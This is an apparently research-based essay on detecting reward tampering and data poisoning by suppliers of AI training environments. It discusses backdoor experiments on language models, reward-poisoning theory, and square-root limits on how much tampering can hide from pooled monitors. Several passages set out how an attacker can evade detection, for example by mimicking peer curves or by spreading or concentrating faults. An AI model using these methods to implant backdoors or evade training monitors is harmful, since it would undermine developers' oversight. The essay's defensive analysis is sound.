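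The training algorithm adds uncertainty, and the evidence on how much is mixed. Egashira and colleagues got similar results with two other algorithms. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of noisy rewards in which restoring clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, raised final accuracy by about six points. It also matters when the developer records the pass rate. The algorithm DAPO discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, so a monitor that takes its figures after this step leaves out the easiest and hardest groups. A supplier who measured the pass rate over all groups would be trying to match the wrong figure.

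The supplier must also guess which environments the developer will use as peers. If the developer chooses unsuitable peers, the reward monitor could raise many false alarms, and loosening the threshold to stop them would make mimicry easier. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector that compares a model's internal activity with a calibrated normal range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and all of them on another, mainly because the calibration data differed from the tasks.

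Variation between models and seeds is well tested, at least on mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that no training studies yet exist for verifiers of longer, agent-style tasks, which suppliers increasingly sell. How often a determined supplier would mispredict its own curve is still disputed, because none of these experimenters tried to match a target curve.

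### Matching several figures at once

A monitor can make the supplier's problem harder by checking the level of the curve, its slope, the spread of rewards and the response to difficulty together. The gain comes from the way these figures move together in honest environments. Suppose that environments with high pass rates also tend to climb quickly, with a correlation ρ between the two figures. For z-scores z₁ and z₂, the squared distance from normal is

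D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose an environment's pass rate is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its slope is 1.5 below. It passes both separate tests at a threshold of 3, but if the correlation ρ is 0.8, its D² is 22.5. If the two figures are normally distributed, a threshold of about 11.8 gives the joint test the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as each separate test, so the joint test raises an alarm. If both figures were 1.5 above average, D² would be only 2.5, because honest environments often deviate in that way.

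The spread of rewards adds less than it seems to, because for pass-or-fail rewards the pass rate of a group fixes its spread. What spread reveals is how passes are distributed over tasks. If m is the average pass rate of an environment and V is the variance of pass rates between its tasks, then for large groups the average variance within groups is

m(1 − m) − V

With an average of 40%, this is 0.24 if the model passes every task 40% of the time, and zero if it always passes 40% of the tasks and never passes the rest. A fault that pushes a few tasks close to 100% would usually raise V, and a monitor that recorded only the average might miss the fault.

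The response to difficulty is how much the pass rate changes between hard and easy tasks, or between weak and strong models. Random errors always flatten this response by the factor J. In the two-verifier example, a rise in true accuracy from 10% to 80% raises the reported rate from 12.5% to 76.7%, a gain of 64 points instead of 70. But untampered verifiers also make errors that flatten the response. The rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers has a J of about 0.90, slightly worse than the tampered verifier's 0.92, and the language model on the same test has a J of about 0.50. A flat response is therefore a reason to inspect a verifier, but only weak evidence of tampering.

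Checking more figures jointly can help only if the developer has enough honest peers to learn how they vary. With four figures, the monitor must estimate four means, four variances and six correlations, and errors in these estimates make it harder to tell where normal behaviour ends. The benefit also shrinks when the supplier has changed an honest environment only slightly, because the altered version keeps most of the original's pattern. Matching several figures jointly is mathematically harder than matching one, but how much harder it is in practice is untested, since Egashira and colleagues, Zhang, and Rad and colleagues did not study an attacker who was trying to match a baseline.

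### What the poisoning experiments recorded

Guo and colleagues' experiments are the most direct evidence on whether deliberate poisoning disturbs reward curves. They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 tasks in mathematics, science and programming, or about 2%. The unchanged verifier still rewarded correct answers. Over the whole run, the reward curve did not deviate significantly, and neither did the curve for entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are. Benchmark scores after poisoned and clean training differed by at most 1.4 points in the main comparison, which covered five models and three subjects. Yet when the trigger was present, Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics produced harmful output in 67.1% of cases, compared with 15.6% after clean training.

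The spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts fell as the harmful behaviour became more common. The spread also falls when a model masters an honest task, once the pass rate is above one half, because the attempts in a group increasingly get the same reward. A fall is therefore suspicious only if it is faster than in comparable honest tasks. Guo and colleagues could see the trend because they knew which prompts they had poisoned. A developer would have to sort the rewards by supplier or environment to find it.

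The poison's visibility depends heavily on that sorting. Suppose the poisoned tasks end at a pass rate of 0.9 and the honest ones at 0.3, with the usual standard deviation of 0.08 between honest environments. If the poison makes up 2% of the tasks behind a recorded average, it raises the average by 0.012, which is a z of 0.15. If it makes up 20% of one supplier's tasks, it raises that supplier's average by 0.12, a z of 1.5. A supplier with only poisoned tasks would have a z of 7.5. The flat curves in Guo and colleagues' experiments show that monitoring a whole run is inadequate against this attack, but they don't show whether monitoring each supplier separately would have caught it.

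Guo and colleagues ran their main experiments on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with one further test on a reasoning model of 1.5 billion, all far smaller than the models leading laboratories train. The method worked only for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training in general. It also needs long instructions in the poisoned prompts, which they concede are easier to detect than short triggers. Searching the prompts might therefore reveal the poisoning even when the reward curves do not.

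Boisvert and colleagues measured task success after training, in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy recorded examples, or traces, and no verifier assigns rewards. On a customer-service benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B completed 22.6% of tasks before training and 43.8% after training on traces of which 5% were poisoned, and the backdoor worked every time. A developer who saw task success nearly double might well be pleased with the data. The poison probably did not cause the increase, since clean traces produced about the same level of success.

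The disguise depended on the harmful action not interfering with the task. Leaking a user's data took one extra step, and the agent could then finish its work. When the planted action sent a web agent to another site, task success was only 5%. A monitor of success rates would have a much better chance of catching this second kind of harm, though Boisvert and colleagues did not test one. They tested models that screen text for harmful content and the detector of internal activity. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues tested a reward monitor that compares suppliers.

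Boisvert and colleagues also took a model that already had the backdoor and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3% over three passes through the data, while the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. The rewards did not penalize the backdoor because the trigger never appeared in those tasks. A reward monitor would have recorded a normal curve from an untampered environment, since the poison had entered the model earlier in training.

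## What theory says about tampering with rewards under a detector

None of these experiments tested an attacker against a detector of altered rewards. Theorists have studied this problem in simpler settings, where they can prove how much an attacker can do without raising an alarm. The simplest is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average. To collect as much reward as possible, it has to divide its choices between arms it knows little about and the best one it has found so far.

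In *reward poisoning*, an attacker alters the rewards before they reach the learner. Bandit researchers usually count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the attacker's *target arm* in almost every round and the total alteration grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The attacker usually lowers the rewards of the other arms. The learner soon stops choosing those arms, so the attacker then has little left to alter.

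### Testing whether an arm's rewards have changed

Lowering an arm's rewards partway through leaves a trace, since the early and late rewards no longer look like draws from one distribution. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, built a detector on this fact. It is a *test of homogeneity*, a kind of test that hydrologists have used to check rainfall records. After n rewards from an arm, the detector draws an interval around the arm's running average, reaching a distance β(n) on either side:

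β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · ln(π²Nn² / 3δ) )

Here σ is the noise level of the rewards, N is the number of arms, and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the learner will tolerate. The detector raises an alarm when the intervals computed for one arm at different times no longer share a point.

With ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in some of Wang and colleagues' simulations, β is 0.36 after one reward, 0.15 after ten and 0.056 after 100. If an arm first pays 0.80, its first interval runs from 0.44 to 1.16. An average of 0.40 after 100 rewards gives an interval from about 0.34 to 0.46, which still overlaps the first. An average of 0.35 gives an interval that ends at about 0.41, so the two no longer overlap and the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who wants to stay undetected therefore cannot pull an arm's average more than β(1) + β(n) below its first reward. As n grows, β(n) shrinks towards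 zero, so the lowest safe average in this example rises towards 0.44.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from the formula. If nobody tampers, the average of n rewards from an arm misses that arm's true average by β(n) or more with probability at most 6δ/(π²Nn²). Summing this bound over every n gives δ/N, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, and summing over the N arms gives δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true average, so each arm's intervals overlap.

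With δ at 0.05, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. The simple reward monitor described earlier would keep producing false alarms every day. The stronger guarantee requires a wider interval, which after 100 rewards extends 0.056 either way, compared with about 0.020 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval. The guarantee also does not depend on keeping δ secret, since Wang and colleagues assume that everyone knows it.

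### When an undetected attack must fail

Wang and colleagues studied two standard learning algorithms. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total. The other, ε-greedy, picks the arm with the highest average, apart from random choices that become rarer over time. Against either of them, an undetected attack fails with high probability if

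r₁ − μ_K > β(1)

where r₁ is the reward from the first arm the learner tries and μ_K is the true average of the target arm.

In the example, r₁ is 0.80 and β(1) is 0.36. If the target arm's average reward is 0.30, the gap is 0.50 and the attack fails. Once the learner has tried the first arm often enough, the attacker cannot hold that arm's average much below 0.44 without setting off the alarm, so it looks better than the target. Raising the target's rewards would not help, because the increase would add to the total amount of tampering in nearly every round. If the target's average reward is 0.50, the gap is only 0.30, and an undetected attack can succeed with high probability. The outcome depends partly on the noise in the first reward, which neither side controls. But if the first arm's true average exceeds the target's by a little more than 0.60, any attack that reliably succeeds in long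 runs will set off the alarm at least about 95% of the time.

The result does not extend to every algorithm. Wang and colleagues proved a similar limit, with 2β(1) in place of β(1), for a wider class of algorithms with restricted randomness. They also constructed, only as counterexamples, randomised algorithms that learn well when nobody interferes but against which an undetected attack almost always succeeds, whatever the target arm and the first reward. Training a language model involves a great deal of randomness, and nobody has shown whether such a limit applies to it.

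A more basic weakness for a developer who buys environments is that the test detects change, so it cannot detect a reward rule that was wrong from the beginning. If tampering lowers all of an arm's rewards by the same amount, the differences between the running averages are the same as they would be without tampering. A supplier who builds a fault into a verifier before delivery can tamper with rewards in this consistent way.

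The condition that protects the learner also fails for pass-or-fail rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 the appropriate σ is ½, which makes β(1) about 1.8. Two such rewards can differ by at most 1, so the condition can never hold. A developer could avoid this by treating the average of 400 independent attempts as a single reward, which cuts β(1) to about 0.09. But then the test would raise an alarm in any environment where the model learns successfully. If the first batch has a pass rate of 0.20 and learning raises the running average over ten batches to 0.40, the intervals no longer overlap, even though no one has tampered with the rewards.

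The test is therefore better suited to figures that training should not affect, such as the pass rate of a frozen copy of the model on a fixed set of tasks. If a supplier who hosts the verifier changed the verifier's rules during training, this pass rate could change, and the developer would have a false-alarm guarantee to support any suspicion of tampering.

### How large a reward change has to be

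A choice in a bandit affects only its own reward, but in full reinforcement learning an action can also change the situation the learner faces next. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, in which the learner moves between states by taking actions, and the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

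Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an attacker can achieve by changing each reward by at most Δ. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of Q* and improves them with experience. Adding Δ at every step raises a value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no attack can hold an estimate further than this from its true value. To make a worse action look better than the best one, the attacker has to close the gap between them by pushing one estimate down and the other up. If g is the smallest such gap in any state, the learner therefore ends up with the right policy whenever

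Δ < (1 − γ)g / 2

A chain of five states illustrates this. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, and the attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end. With γ at 0.9, the attack is impossible if Δ is below 0.0069, which is less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal, and provably possible if Δ is above 0.132. The theorems don't settle the range in between, but attacks succeeded in simulation at 0.1, the smallest value tried.

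A task with one answer and one reward has no future rewards to discount, so γ drops out and the limit becomes g/2. With pass-or-fail rewards, a right answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, so the limit is ½. If the limit is read as a condition on averages, it fits what Rad and colleagues found: random errors slow learning but do not reverse it, as long as right answers still pass more often than wrong ones.

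The limit on the average change in reward applies to each kind of answer separately. A verifier that errs on only 4% of answers overall can still exceed it. If it gets every answer of one kind wrong and all others right, the average change for that kind is 1, twice the limit. Reward monitors measure overall averages, which are weak evidence of whether an environment meets this condition.

### Attackers who can watch the learner

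Zhang and colleagues define a non-adaptive attacker as one that can base each reward change only on the current state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker can also respond to what the learner has learned so far.

An adaptive attacker can be much faster than a non-adaptive one. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the learner happens to explore the states that matter, which under ε-greedy exploration can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use the rewards to lead the learner there. In grid-like environments, this takes at most a polynomial number of steps if the attacker wants to control behaviour in only a few states.

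In the five-state example, the learner departed from the attacker's policy for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 under a non-adaptive attack and 30.4 steps under an adaptive one. This comparison overstates the advantage of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker by only 0.2. In a fairer test on chains of three to 12 states, both kinds of attacker had the same generous limit of 2. The number of steps on which the learner departed from the attacker's policy grew roughly exponentially with chain length under the best non-adaptive attack found, and linearly under adaptive attacks. When the limit was 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

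So adapting helps the attacker when they can also make large changes. In the chain, a developer who checked each reward against its permitted range would often notice a change of 1, which is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. This check is weaker for verifiers that return only 0 or 1, because reversing a verdict is the largest possible change but both values are always permitted.

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker read the learner's table of estimates, which no environment supplier could do with a developer's model. But *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker without this access, who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and sees only states, actions and rewards. The attacker gathers information from the early learners in a series and attacks the later ones. With suitable settings,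 this attack is nearly as efficient as the best known attack by someone with full information.

The proof requires learners whose share of clearly suboptimal actions shrinks towards zero as they gain experience. Nobody has established this for language models. But a supplier who hosts an environment for several customers, or for successive models from one customer, observes the behaviour of a series of learners. So keeping the weights and the training algorithm secret is not enough to make such a supplier non-adaptive.

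### When the environment itself resists

When a modern model learns about one action, its behaviour in similar situations also changes, and tables of separate values don't capture this. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple form of this effect by using *linear* Markov decision processes. In these, a list of numerical features describes each pair of state and action, and both the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of those features. An attacker who changes the weights to make one action look worse also changes the apparent reward of every action that shares its features.

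A learner can be protected when rewards are linear in features that actions share. Suppose that, in a one-step problem, action A has features (1, 0), action B has (0, 1) and the attacker's target has (½, ½). Whatever the weights, the target's reward is halfway between the rewards of A and B, so it can never exceed both, and the attacker cannot make the target the single best action. If each action had its own feature, the attacker could do this by lowering the rewards of A and B.

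For longer tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn the question into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The problem is to find altered weights that make the target policy better than every alternative by the largest possible margin, ε, at each state the policy reaches. The weights must stay within a fixed size, and the rewards for the target actions must not change, so the attacker alters no rewards once the learner complies. An attack whose total change to the rewards grows slowly exists if and only if the best margin, ε*, is above zero. Otherwise the environment is *intrinsically robust*, and misleading even a learner without special defences can require a large total change. If a limit on each reward change replaces the limit on weights, the same method recovers Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold, which is 0.132 in the chain example.

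Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using a learning program that produced approximate linear descriptions of each. The attacker reached its goal in 97% to 100% of cases where ε* was positive, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it was not. The same task could be classed as vulnerable or robust depending on which description the program had learned, and they warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear task. Developers cannot yet calculate ε* for a language model, but the result suggests that the shared structure that lets a model generalise could sometimes hinder an attacker.

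### Fixed rewards and hidden triggers

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' attacker wants to control the learner's whole policy and accepts a collapse in its ordinary performance. A backdoor attacker has to preserve that performance while teaching the learner a hidden response to a trigger. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) examines whether an attacker can do both with *static* reward poisoning, which gives a fixed bonus for the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and a fixed penalty for any other action.

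Two counterexamples prove that static poisoning, which uses a fixed bonus, cannot always teach a model the backdoor while preserving its performance on the honest task. In the first, another action leads to later rewards that outweigh the bonus, however large the attacker makes it, so the model never learns the backdoor. In the second, the bonus makes a longer route to the finish more profitable than the short one, so the model performs worse on the honest task and the drop is visible in its returns. An attacker who adjusts the rewards to the model's current policy can, in theory, always achieve both aims in the long run.

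The experiments covered six environments, including driving, stock trading and Atari games. The adaptive attack installed its backdoor with a 100% success rate in all of them, and the poisoned models' average return was at least 96.5% of the clean models'. Rathbun and colleagues plotted return curves for two tasks in their main results, and in both the curve was indistinguishable from that of clean training. Two earlier static attacks did much worse on a motorway-merging task, with success rates of 57% and 0.2%, but both exceeded 99% on the Atari game *Breakout*. Static attacks can therefore still work in many environments, even though the theorem shows that no single one works in all of them.

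The attacker in these experiments has broken into the training machine, where it sees each finished episode and can alter the observations and rewards before the model learns from them. A supplier who hosts a complete environment has much of the same access, because the verifier typically runs after the attempt has ended. The adaptive attack's reward changes can become arbitrarily large, which would make them stand out in a search for outliers. Rathbun and colleagues recommend such detection, along with isolated training systems.

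### Learning safely from poisoned rewards

A developer who cannot rule out tampering might instead choose a policy that does reasonably well even if the rewards are false. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows how to do this, assuming the attacker makes the smallest total change (measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes) that puts the target policy ahead of every other by a chosen margin. The defender sees only the altered rewards, works out which true rewards could have led to them, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

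Suppose option A has a true reward of 0.9, option B has 0.5, and the attacker wants B to lead by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A by 0.25 and raises B by 0.25, so the defender sees 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B. If the defender knows that this attacker always aims for a margin of 0.1, that exact gap is suspicious. The true rewards could then be 0.65 + x for A and 0.75 − x for B, for any x from zero upwards. Choosing A and B equally often yields an average true reward of 0.70 whatever x is, and no other mixture guarantees more. An undefended learner would always choose B and earn a true reward of 0.5.

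The developer can calculate the defended policy's score under the poisoned rewards, and in general its true score is at least that high. This guarantee is useful because it does not require anyone to detect the attack. In two small simulated environments, the defence also clearly improved on the attacker's policy, as long as the defender did not underestimate the margin.

If the defender underestimates the attacker's margin, the protection disappears completely. In the example, a defender who believed that attackers never use a margin above 0.05 would take the gap of 0.1 as honest and choose B. Too much caution also loses reward. If the rewards really were 0.65 and 0.75, mixing the options would lose 0.05 per choice. An attacker who knows the assumed margin can exceed it by changing the rewards somewhat more, and Banihashem and colleagues leave that case to future work. The defence is also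 poorly suited to stopping a mimic. A supplier who is trying to match other environments' curves has no particular reason to make the smallest possible change, and so may not leave the regularity that the defender needs.

### What hosting and freezing achieve

These results give a developer a good reason to run environments on its own machines from a fixed copy. Doing so makes the supplier a non-adaptive attacker, which makes some attacks much slower. In Rathbun and colleagues' counterexamples, a fixed bonus fails altogether.

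Moving the software in-house does not guarantee that it can't adapt to the model during training. An environment with internet access could report on the model and receive new instructions, and one that stores information between attempts could adjust to the model's progress on its own. To prevent both, the developer has to block outside connections and restore the delivered copy before each attempt. Even then, a fixed verifier can infer something about the stage of training from the skill shown in the attempt it is scoring. Updates also allow adaptation, though more slowly, if the supplier receives detailed pass rates before delivering a new version. The developer can limit this by giving less detailed feedback and by treating each version as a new, untested environment.

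Freezing also does not help against a fault that needs no adjustment, such as the poisoned prompts that Guo and colleagues finalized before training began. Rathbun and colleagues' counterexamples both rely on rewards that arrive after the triggered action, so they do not apply to a task that ends with a single answer and a single reward. For such tasks, there is no proof that a static attack must fail or become visible.

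### Assumptions that language models break

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees assume a finite table of states and actions, and a learner that tries every combination infinitely often. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces could write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 pieces each. It will only ever try a tiny fraction of them, and how it treats the rest depends on how it generalises. The guarantees describe what happens eventually, so they are little help in predicting the result of a training run of a few hundred steps.

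Even a small change to rewards can have a large effect in GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. Suppose all eight attempts in a group should receive a reward of 1, but a verifier with graded scores gives four of them 1.01. The average is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. In Q-learning, a change of 0.01 could not reverse a preference between two actions if their values were far enough apart, but here it produces the entire training signal. Developers can prevent this by allowing only a few reward values or by leaving out the division.

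All six theories also assume a true reward that the attacker then alters. When a supplier writes the verifier, the developer may have no independent record of what the reward should have been. The thresholds and costs depend on the size of the alteration, which the developer then can't know without building a second scorer.

The theory is too pessimistic in one respect, because it usually assumes that the attacker can tamper with all of the learner's rewards, whereas a supplier controls only those from its own environments. If a supplier provides 5% of the tasks in a run, training on the other 95% may lead the model to behave differently in similar situations. None of the six theories includes this competing influence, so a developer cannot use them to work out how small a supplier's share must be before its environments are safe.

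## Spreading a poison thinly across many environments

A supplier that sells a developer hundreds of environments can make the fault in each one too weak to show in a single learning curve, and rely on the number of faults to teach the model the harmful behaviour. The developer can respond with a *pooled test*, which combines the evidence from many environments. Under simple assumptions, the total tampering that can escape such a test grows only with the square root of the number of environments.

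### The square-root law

Suppose a monitor computes a z-score for each of n environments. Without tampering, these scores are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A supplier then raises every score by e. The developer adds up the scores and divides by √n:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

An honest Z also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the variances of n independent scores add up to n. Tampering raises the mean of the sum by ne, and so raises the mean of Z by ne/√n, or e√n. To keep the risk of detection fixed, the supplier has to hold this pooled score at some constant c. The shift in each environment is then e = c/√n, and the total shift is

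T = ne = c√n

At a pooled score of 1, the supplier can shift each of 400 environments by 0.05, for a total of 20. With 1,600 environments, it can shift each by only 0.025, but the total doubles to 40. If the supplier kept the shift at 0.05 while its catalogue grew to 10,000 environments, the pooled score would average 5.

In the running example, honest pass rates have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, so a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is 0.4 points. Separate tests are nearly useless against a shift this small. With a threshold of 3, they would raise an average of 0.64 high-side alarms across 400 environments, compared with 0.54 if nobody had tampered. A pooled test with the same threshold is not much better when the expected pooled score, c, is 1, since it detects the supplier only 2.3% of the time. A supplier who accepts an even chance of detection could raise c to 3,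 for a total shift of 60 standard deviations across all the environments. This total grows slowly with the number of environments, which helps the developer. The same calculation applies to a fault spread over many weeks, provided the monitor's baseline stays fixed.

No test can eliminate the supplier's allowance, because small shifts produce very little evidence. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. It is zero when the distributions are equal and never negative, so it has a minimum at zero shift and grows with the square of the shift near that point. Halving a small shift therefore leaves about a quarter of the evidence. For the z-scores above, n environments give D = ne²/2. For any test, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed detections add up to at least 1 − √(D/2). At a pooled score of 1, D is ½ and the two error rates add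 up to at least 0.5.

Anumula, Yardi and Ravi (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, applied this reasoning to a setting close to that of a supplier who hosts environments. A server operator secretly runs extra jobs alongside a customer's, and the customer sees only a usage figure for each busy period. If the server can handle one job a minute and the customer submits one every two minutes, 10,000 busy periods contain about 20,000 legitimate jobs. By their formula, the operator can hide about 110 more while keeping the sum of the customer's two error rates above 0.77. Over 40,000 busy periods, the operator can hide about 220. The number of hidden jobs grows with the square root of the number of busy periods whether the operator reports each period's job count or its length. The choice affects only the constant factor, and reporting the length lets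 the operator hide at least as many jobs.

### When environments move together

The derivation assumes independent environments, which is optimistic. The same model attempts all of them, so an unusually good training run can raise many curves together, and environments from one supplier often share code and authors. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and a pooled score of c allows a total shift of

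T = c√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a developer would struggle to notice in any one pair of environments, raises the total T from 20 to about 45 for 400 environments and from 40 to about 165 for 1,600. When n is large, T is close to cn√ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of environments rather than to its square root. With this correlation, any number of environments gives at most as much evidence as 100 independent ones. A supplier could shift each environment by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.8 percentage points, and the pooled score would never average more than 1, however many there are.

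The developer can recover some of the loss by comparing the supplier with others in the same training run. If the correlation comes from the model, it affects all suppliers' environments alike, and subtracting the average score of other suppliers' environments removes it. With 400 honest peer environments, the total for 400 environments falls from 45 to about 28, and the total for 1,600 falls from 165 to about 89. The totals stay above 20 and 40 because the peer average has its own random error. Subtracting the peer average does not remove correlation that comes from the supplier's own habits, such as a shared template that makes all of its tasks slightly easier for a new model.

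### Hiding a message in many images

The idea of pooling weak evidence against someone who spreads out a secret comes from *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who hides a little data in each of many photographs on a disk. Investigators have a detector that estimates how full of hidden data each picture is, but it makes errors, so testing every picture separately would produce false alarms even on an innocent person's disk.

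In Ker's model, a hider has N pictures and a fixed amount of data to hide, equal to a fraction B of their total capacity. The hider can use a fraction r of the pictures and fill each to a proportion p of its capacity, as long as rp = B. Using all the pictures gives r = 1 and p = B, and using as few as possible gives p = 1 and r = B. The best choice depends on how the investigators pool their evidence, and Ker worked it out for three pooling methods.

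The simplest method counts the pictures with a positive reading. A huge reading counts no more than a tiny one, so the hider should fill a few pictures completely. Concentrating the shift in a few environments works against this test for the same reason. A shift of 0.05 in all 400 environments would produce about eight extra positive z-scores, which is 0.8 standard deviations of the count. Putting the same total shift of 20 into five environments, at 4 each, would produce only 2.5 extra. But separate tests of each environment, with a threshold of 3, would then have an 84% chance of flagging each of the five, so a developer who counts positive scores should also keep the separate tests.

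If the detector averages its readings across the pictures, it makes no difference how the hider divides the data. The most sophisticated method was a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the readings fit the best-fitting pattern of hiding with how well they fit no hiding. Against this test, the hider does best to spread a small amount of data over every picture, but above a certain amount he does better to fill as few pictures as possible. In Ker's calculations, an intermediate spread was never best.

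In tests on 14,000 photographs, with tens of millions of simulated attacks, concentrating the data worked best against the likelihood-ratio test at nearly all the settings Ker could try. He called this counterintuitive, since most people would spread the data thinly. A supplier who assumes that spreading a poison thinly is always safest may likewise be wrong. The average reading generally outperformed the likelihood-ratio test in these tests, although Ker thought the likelihood-ratio test would probably do better in large enough batches.

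Ker found that the amount one can safely hide grows as √N for all three methods, as long as the detector's errors have a finite variance. His detector's errors on these photographs did not, and very large errors were common enough that the safe amount should grow roughly as N to the power 0.62 against the average reading. Rare but extreme learning curves could weaken a pooled test of rewards in a similar way. A developer could limit their influence by capping each z-score before averaging, but this would make the test somewhat less sensitive to concentrated faults.

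The square-root relation has also held in experiments on single images, where the number of pixels replaces the number of pictures. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), an Oxford student project, repeated tests from 2008 with newer hiding and detection methods and found the same relation, perhaps with an additional logarithmic factor.

### Noise and an uncertain baseline

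Research on *covert communication* applies the law to radio. A sender wants to reach a receiver while hiding the transmission itself from an observer, who hears the signal through noise. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) summarises their earlier proof that n uses of a noisy channel can carry a number of hidden bits proportional to √n. A sender who tries to exceed this growth rate will eventually either alert the observer or fail to get the message across.

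The constant in front of √n depends on how much noise the observer cannot remove. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an observer who subtracts every public signal he can predict and then tests the remainder. The constant for the paper's radio signal is proportional to the variance of this remainder, whereas the total shift in pass rates, in percentage points, is proportional to its standard deviation. With a standard deviation of eight points, 400 environments allow a total shift of 160 points at a pooled score of 1. If the developer could reduce the standard deviation to four points by explaining more of the variation between honest environments, for example by adjusting for difficulty, the total would fall to 80.

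Ahmadi and colleagues also found that a sender should put more power where the noise is greater. A supplier facing a pooled test that weights each environment optimally should likewise make each shift proportional to the variance of that environment's honest figure. Suppose 100 of the 400 environments have a standard deviation of 16 points and the rest have eight. The total shift rises from 160 to about 212 points, and 57% of it is in the 100 noisier environments. A developer who can improve only some baselines should therefore start with the least predictable environments.

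All of this assumes that the developer knows what honest behaviour looks like. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude an observer who is permanently uncertain about the noise level, and *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (Wang, Arumugam and Bloch, 2024) lists such uncertainty among the conditions that let hidden traffic grow in proportion to n. If a developer knows an honest mean only to within 0.05 standard deviations, a supplier can shift every environment by that much indefinitely. Across 400 environments, the shifts total 20 standard deviations, which matches the square-root limit at a pooled score of 1. Across 10,000 environments, they total 500, while the limit is only 100.

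Ker had the same problem with photographs. His detector's average error was 0.00018 on the main collection, but 0.005 or more on some other types of image. An error of 0.005 would hardly matter for one picture, but in a large batch, a constant error of that size looks exactly like a hider filling every picture to 0.5% of its capacity, and the pooled tests produced many false alarms. Calibrating the detector on the right type of image solved the problem. When that was impossible, he suggested either allowing for the largest plausible error, which means missing small amounts of hidden data, or estimating the error as part of the test, which still catches data concentrated in a few pictures but misses data spread thinly across many. A developer who compares a supplier's coding environments with a baseline drawn from mathematics tasks would face the same choice.

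### Environments that barely react

Ker's hider treats all images alike, but some show far less trace of hidden data than others. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) gave the sender her own detector so she could hide more data in the images that produced the smallest reaction. They measured how much she could hide in up to 4,096 images while holding the observer's average error rate at 20%. When both sides used the same detector, the safe amount grew roughly as n to the power 0.8, so four times as many images allowed about three times as much data, instead of twice as much. They attribute this to a substantial share of images in which hidden data hardly affects the detector.

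The sender usually did worse when the observer's detector differed from hers. When the observer used a neural network called SRNet, the sender's exponent was 0.79 if she also used SRNet, about 0.65 if she used either of two other networks, and 0.50 if she used an older type of detector. An aggressive strategy, which filled the least reactive images completely, did much worse with the older detector, with an exponent as low as 0.13. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the observer to keep the detector secret and to use one the sender is unlikely to have.

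This gives a developer a stronger reason to keep its monitor secret than the reasons that apply to a single environment. A supplier with a copy of the monitor could try a fault in every environment it sells and keep only the versions that barely change the score. Without a copy, it would have to test on a substitute and may pick the wrong environments. But the evidence comes from images, where a sender can measure the reaction in seconds, while a supplier would need a training run for every trial.

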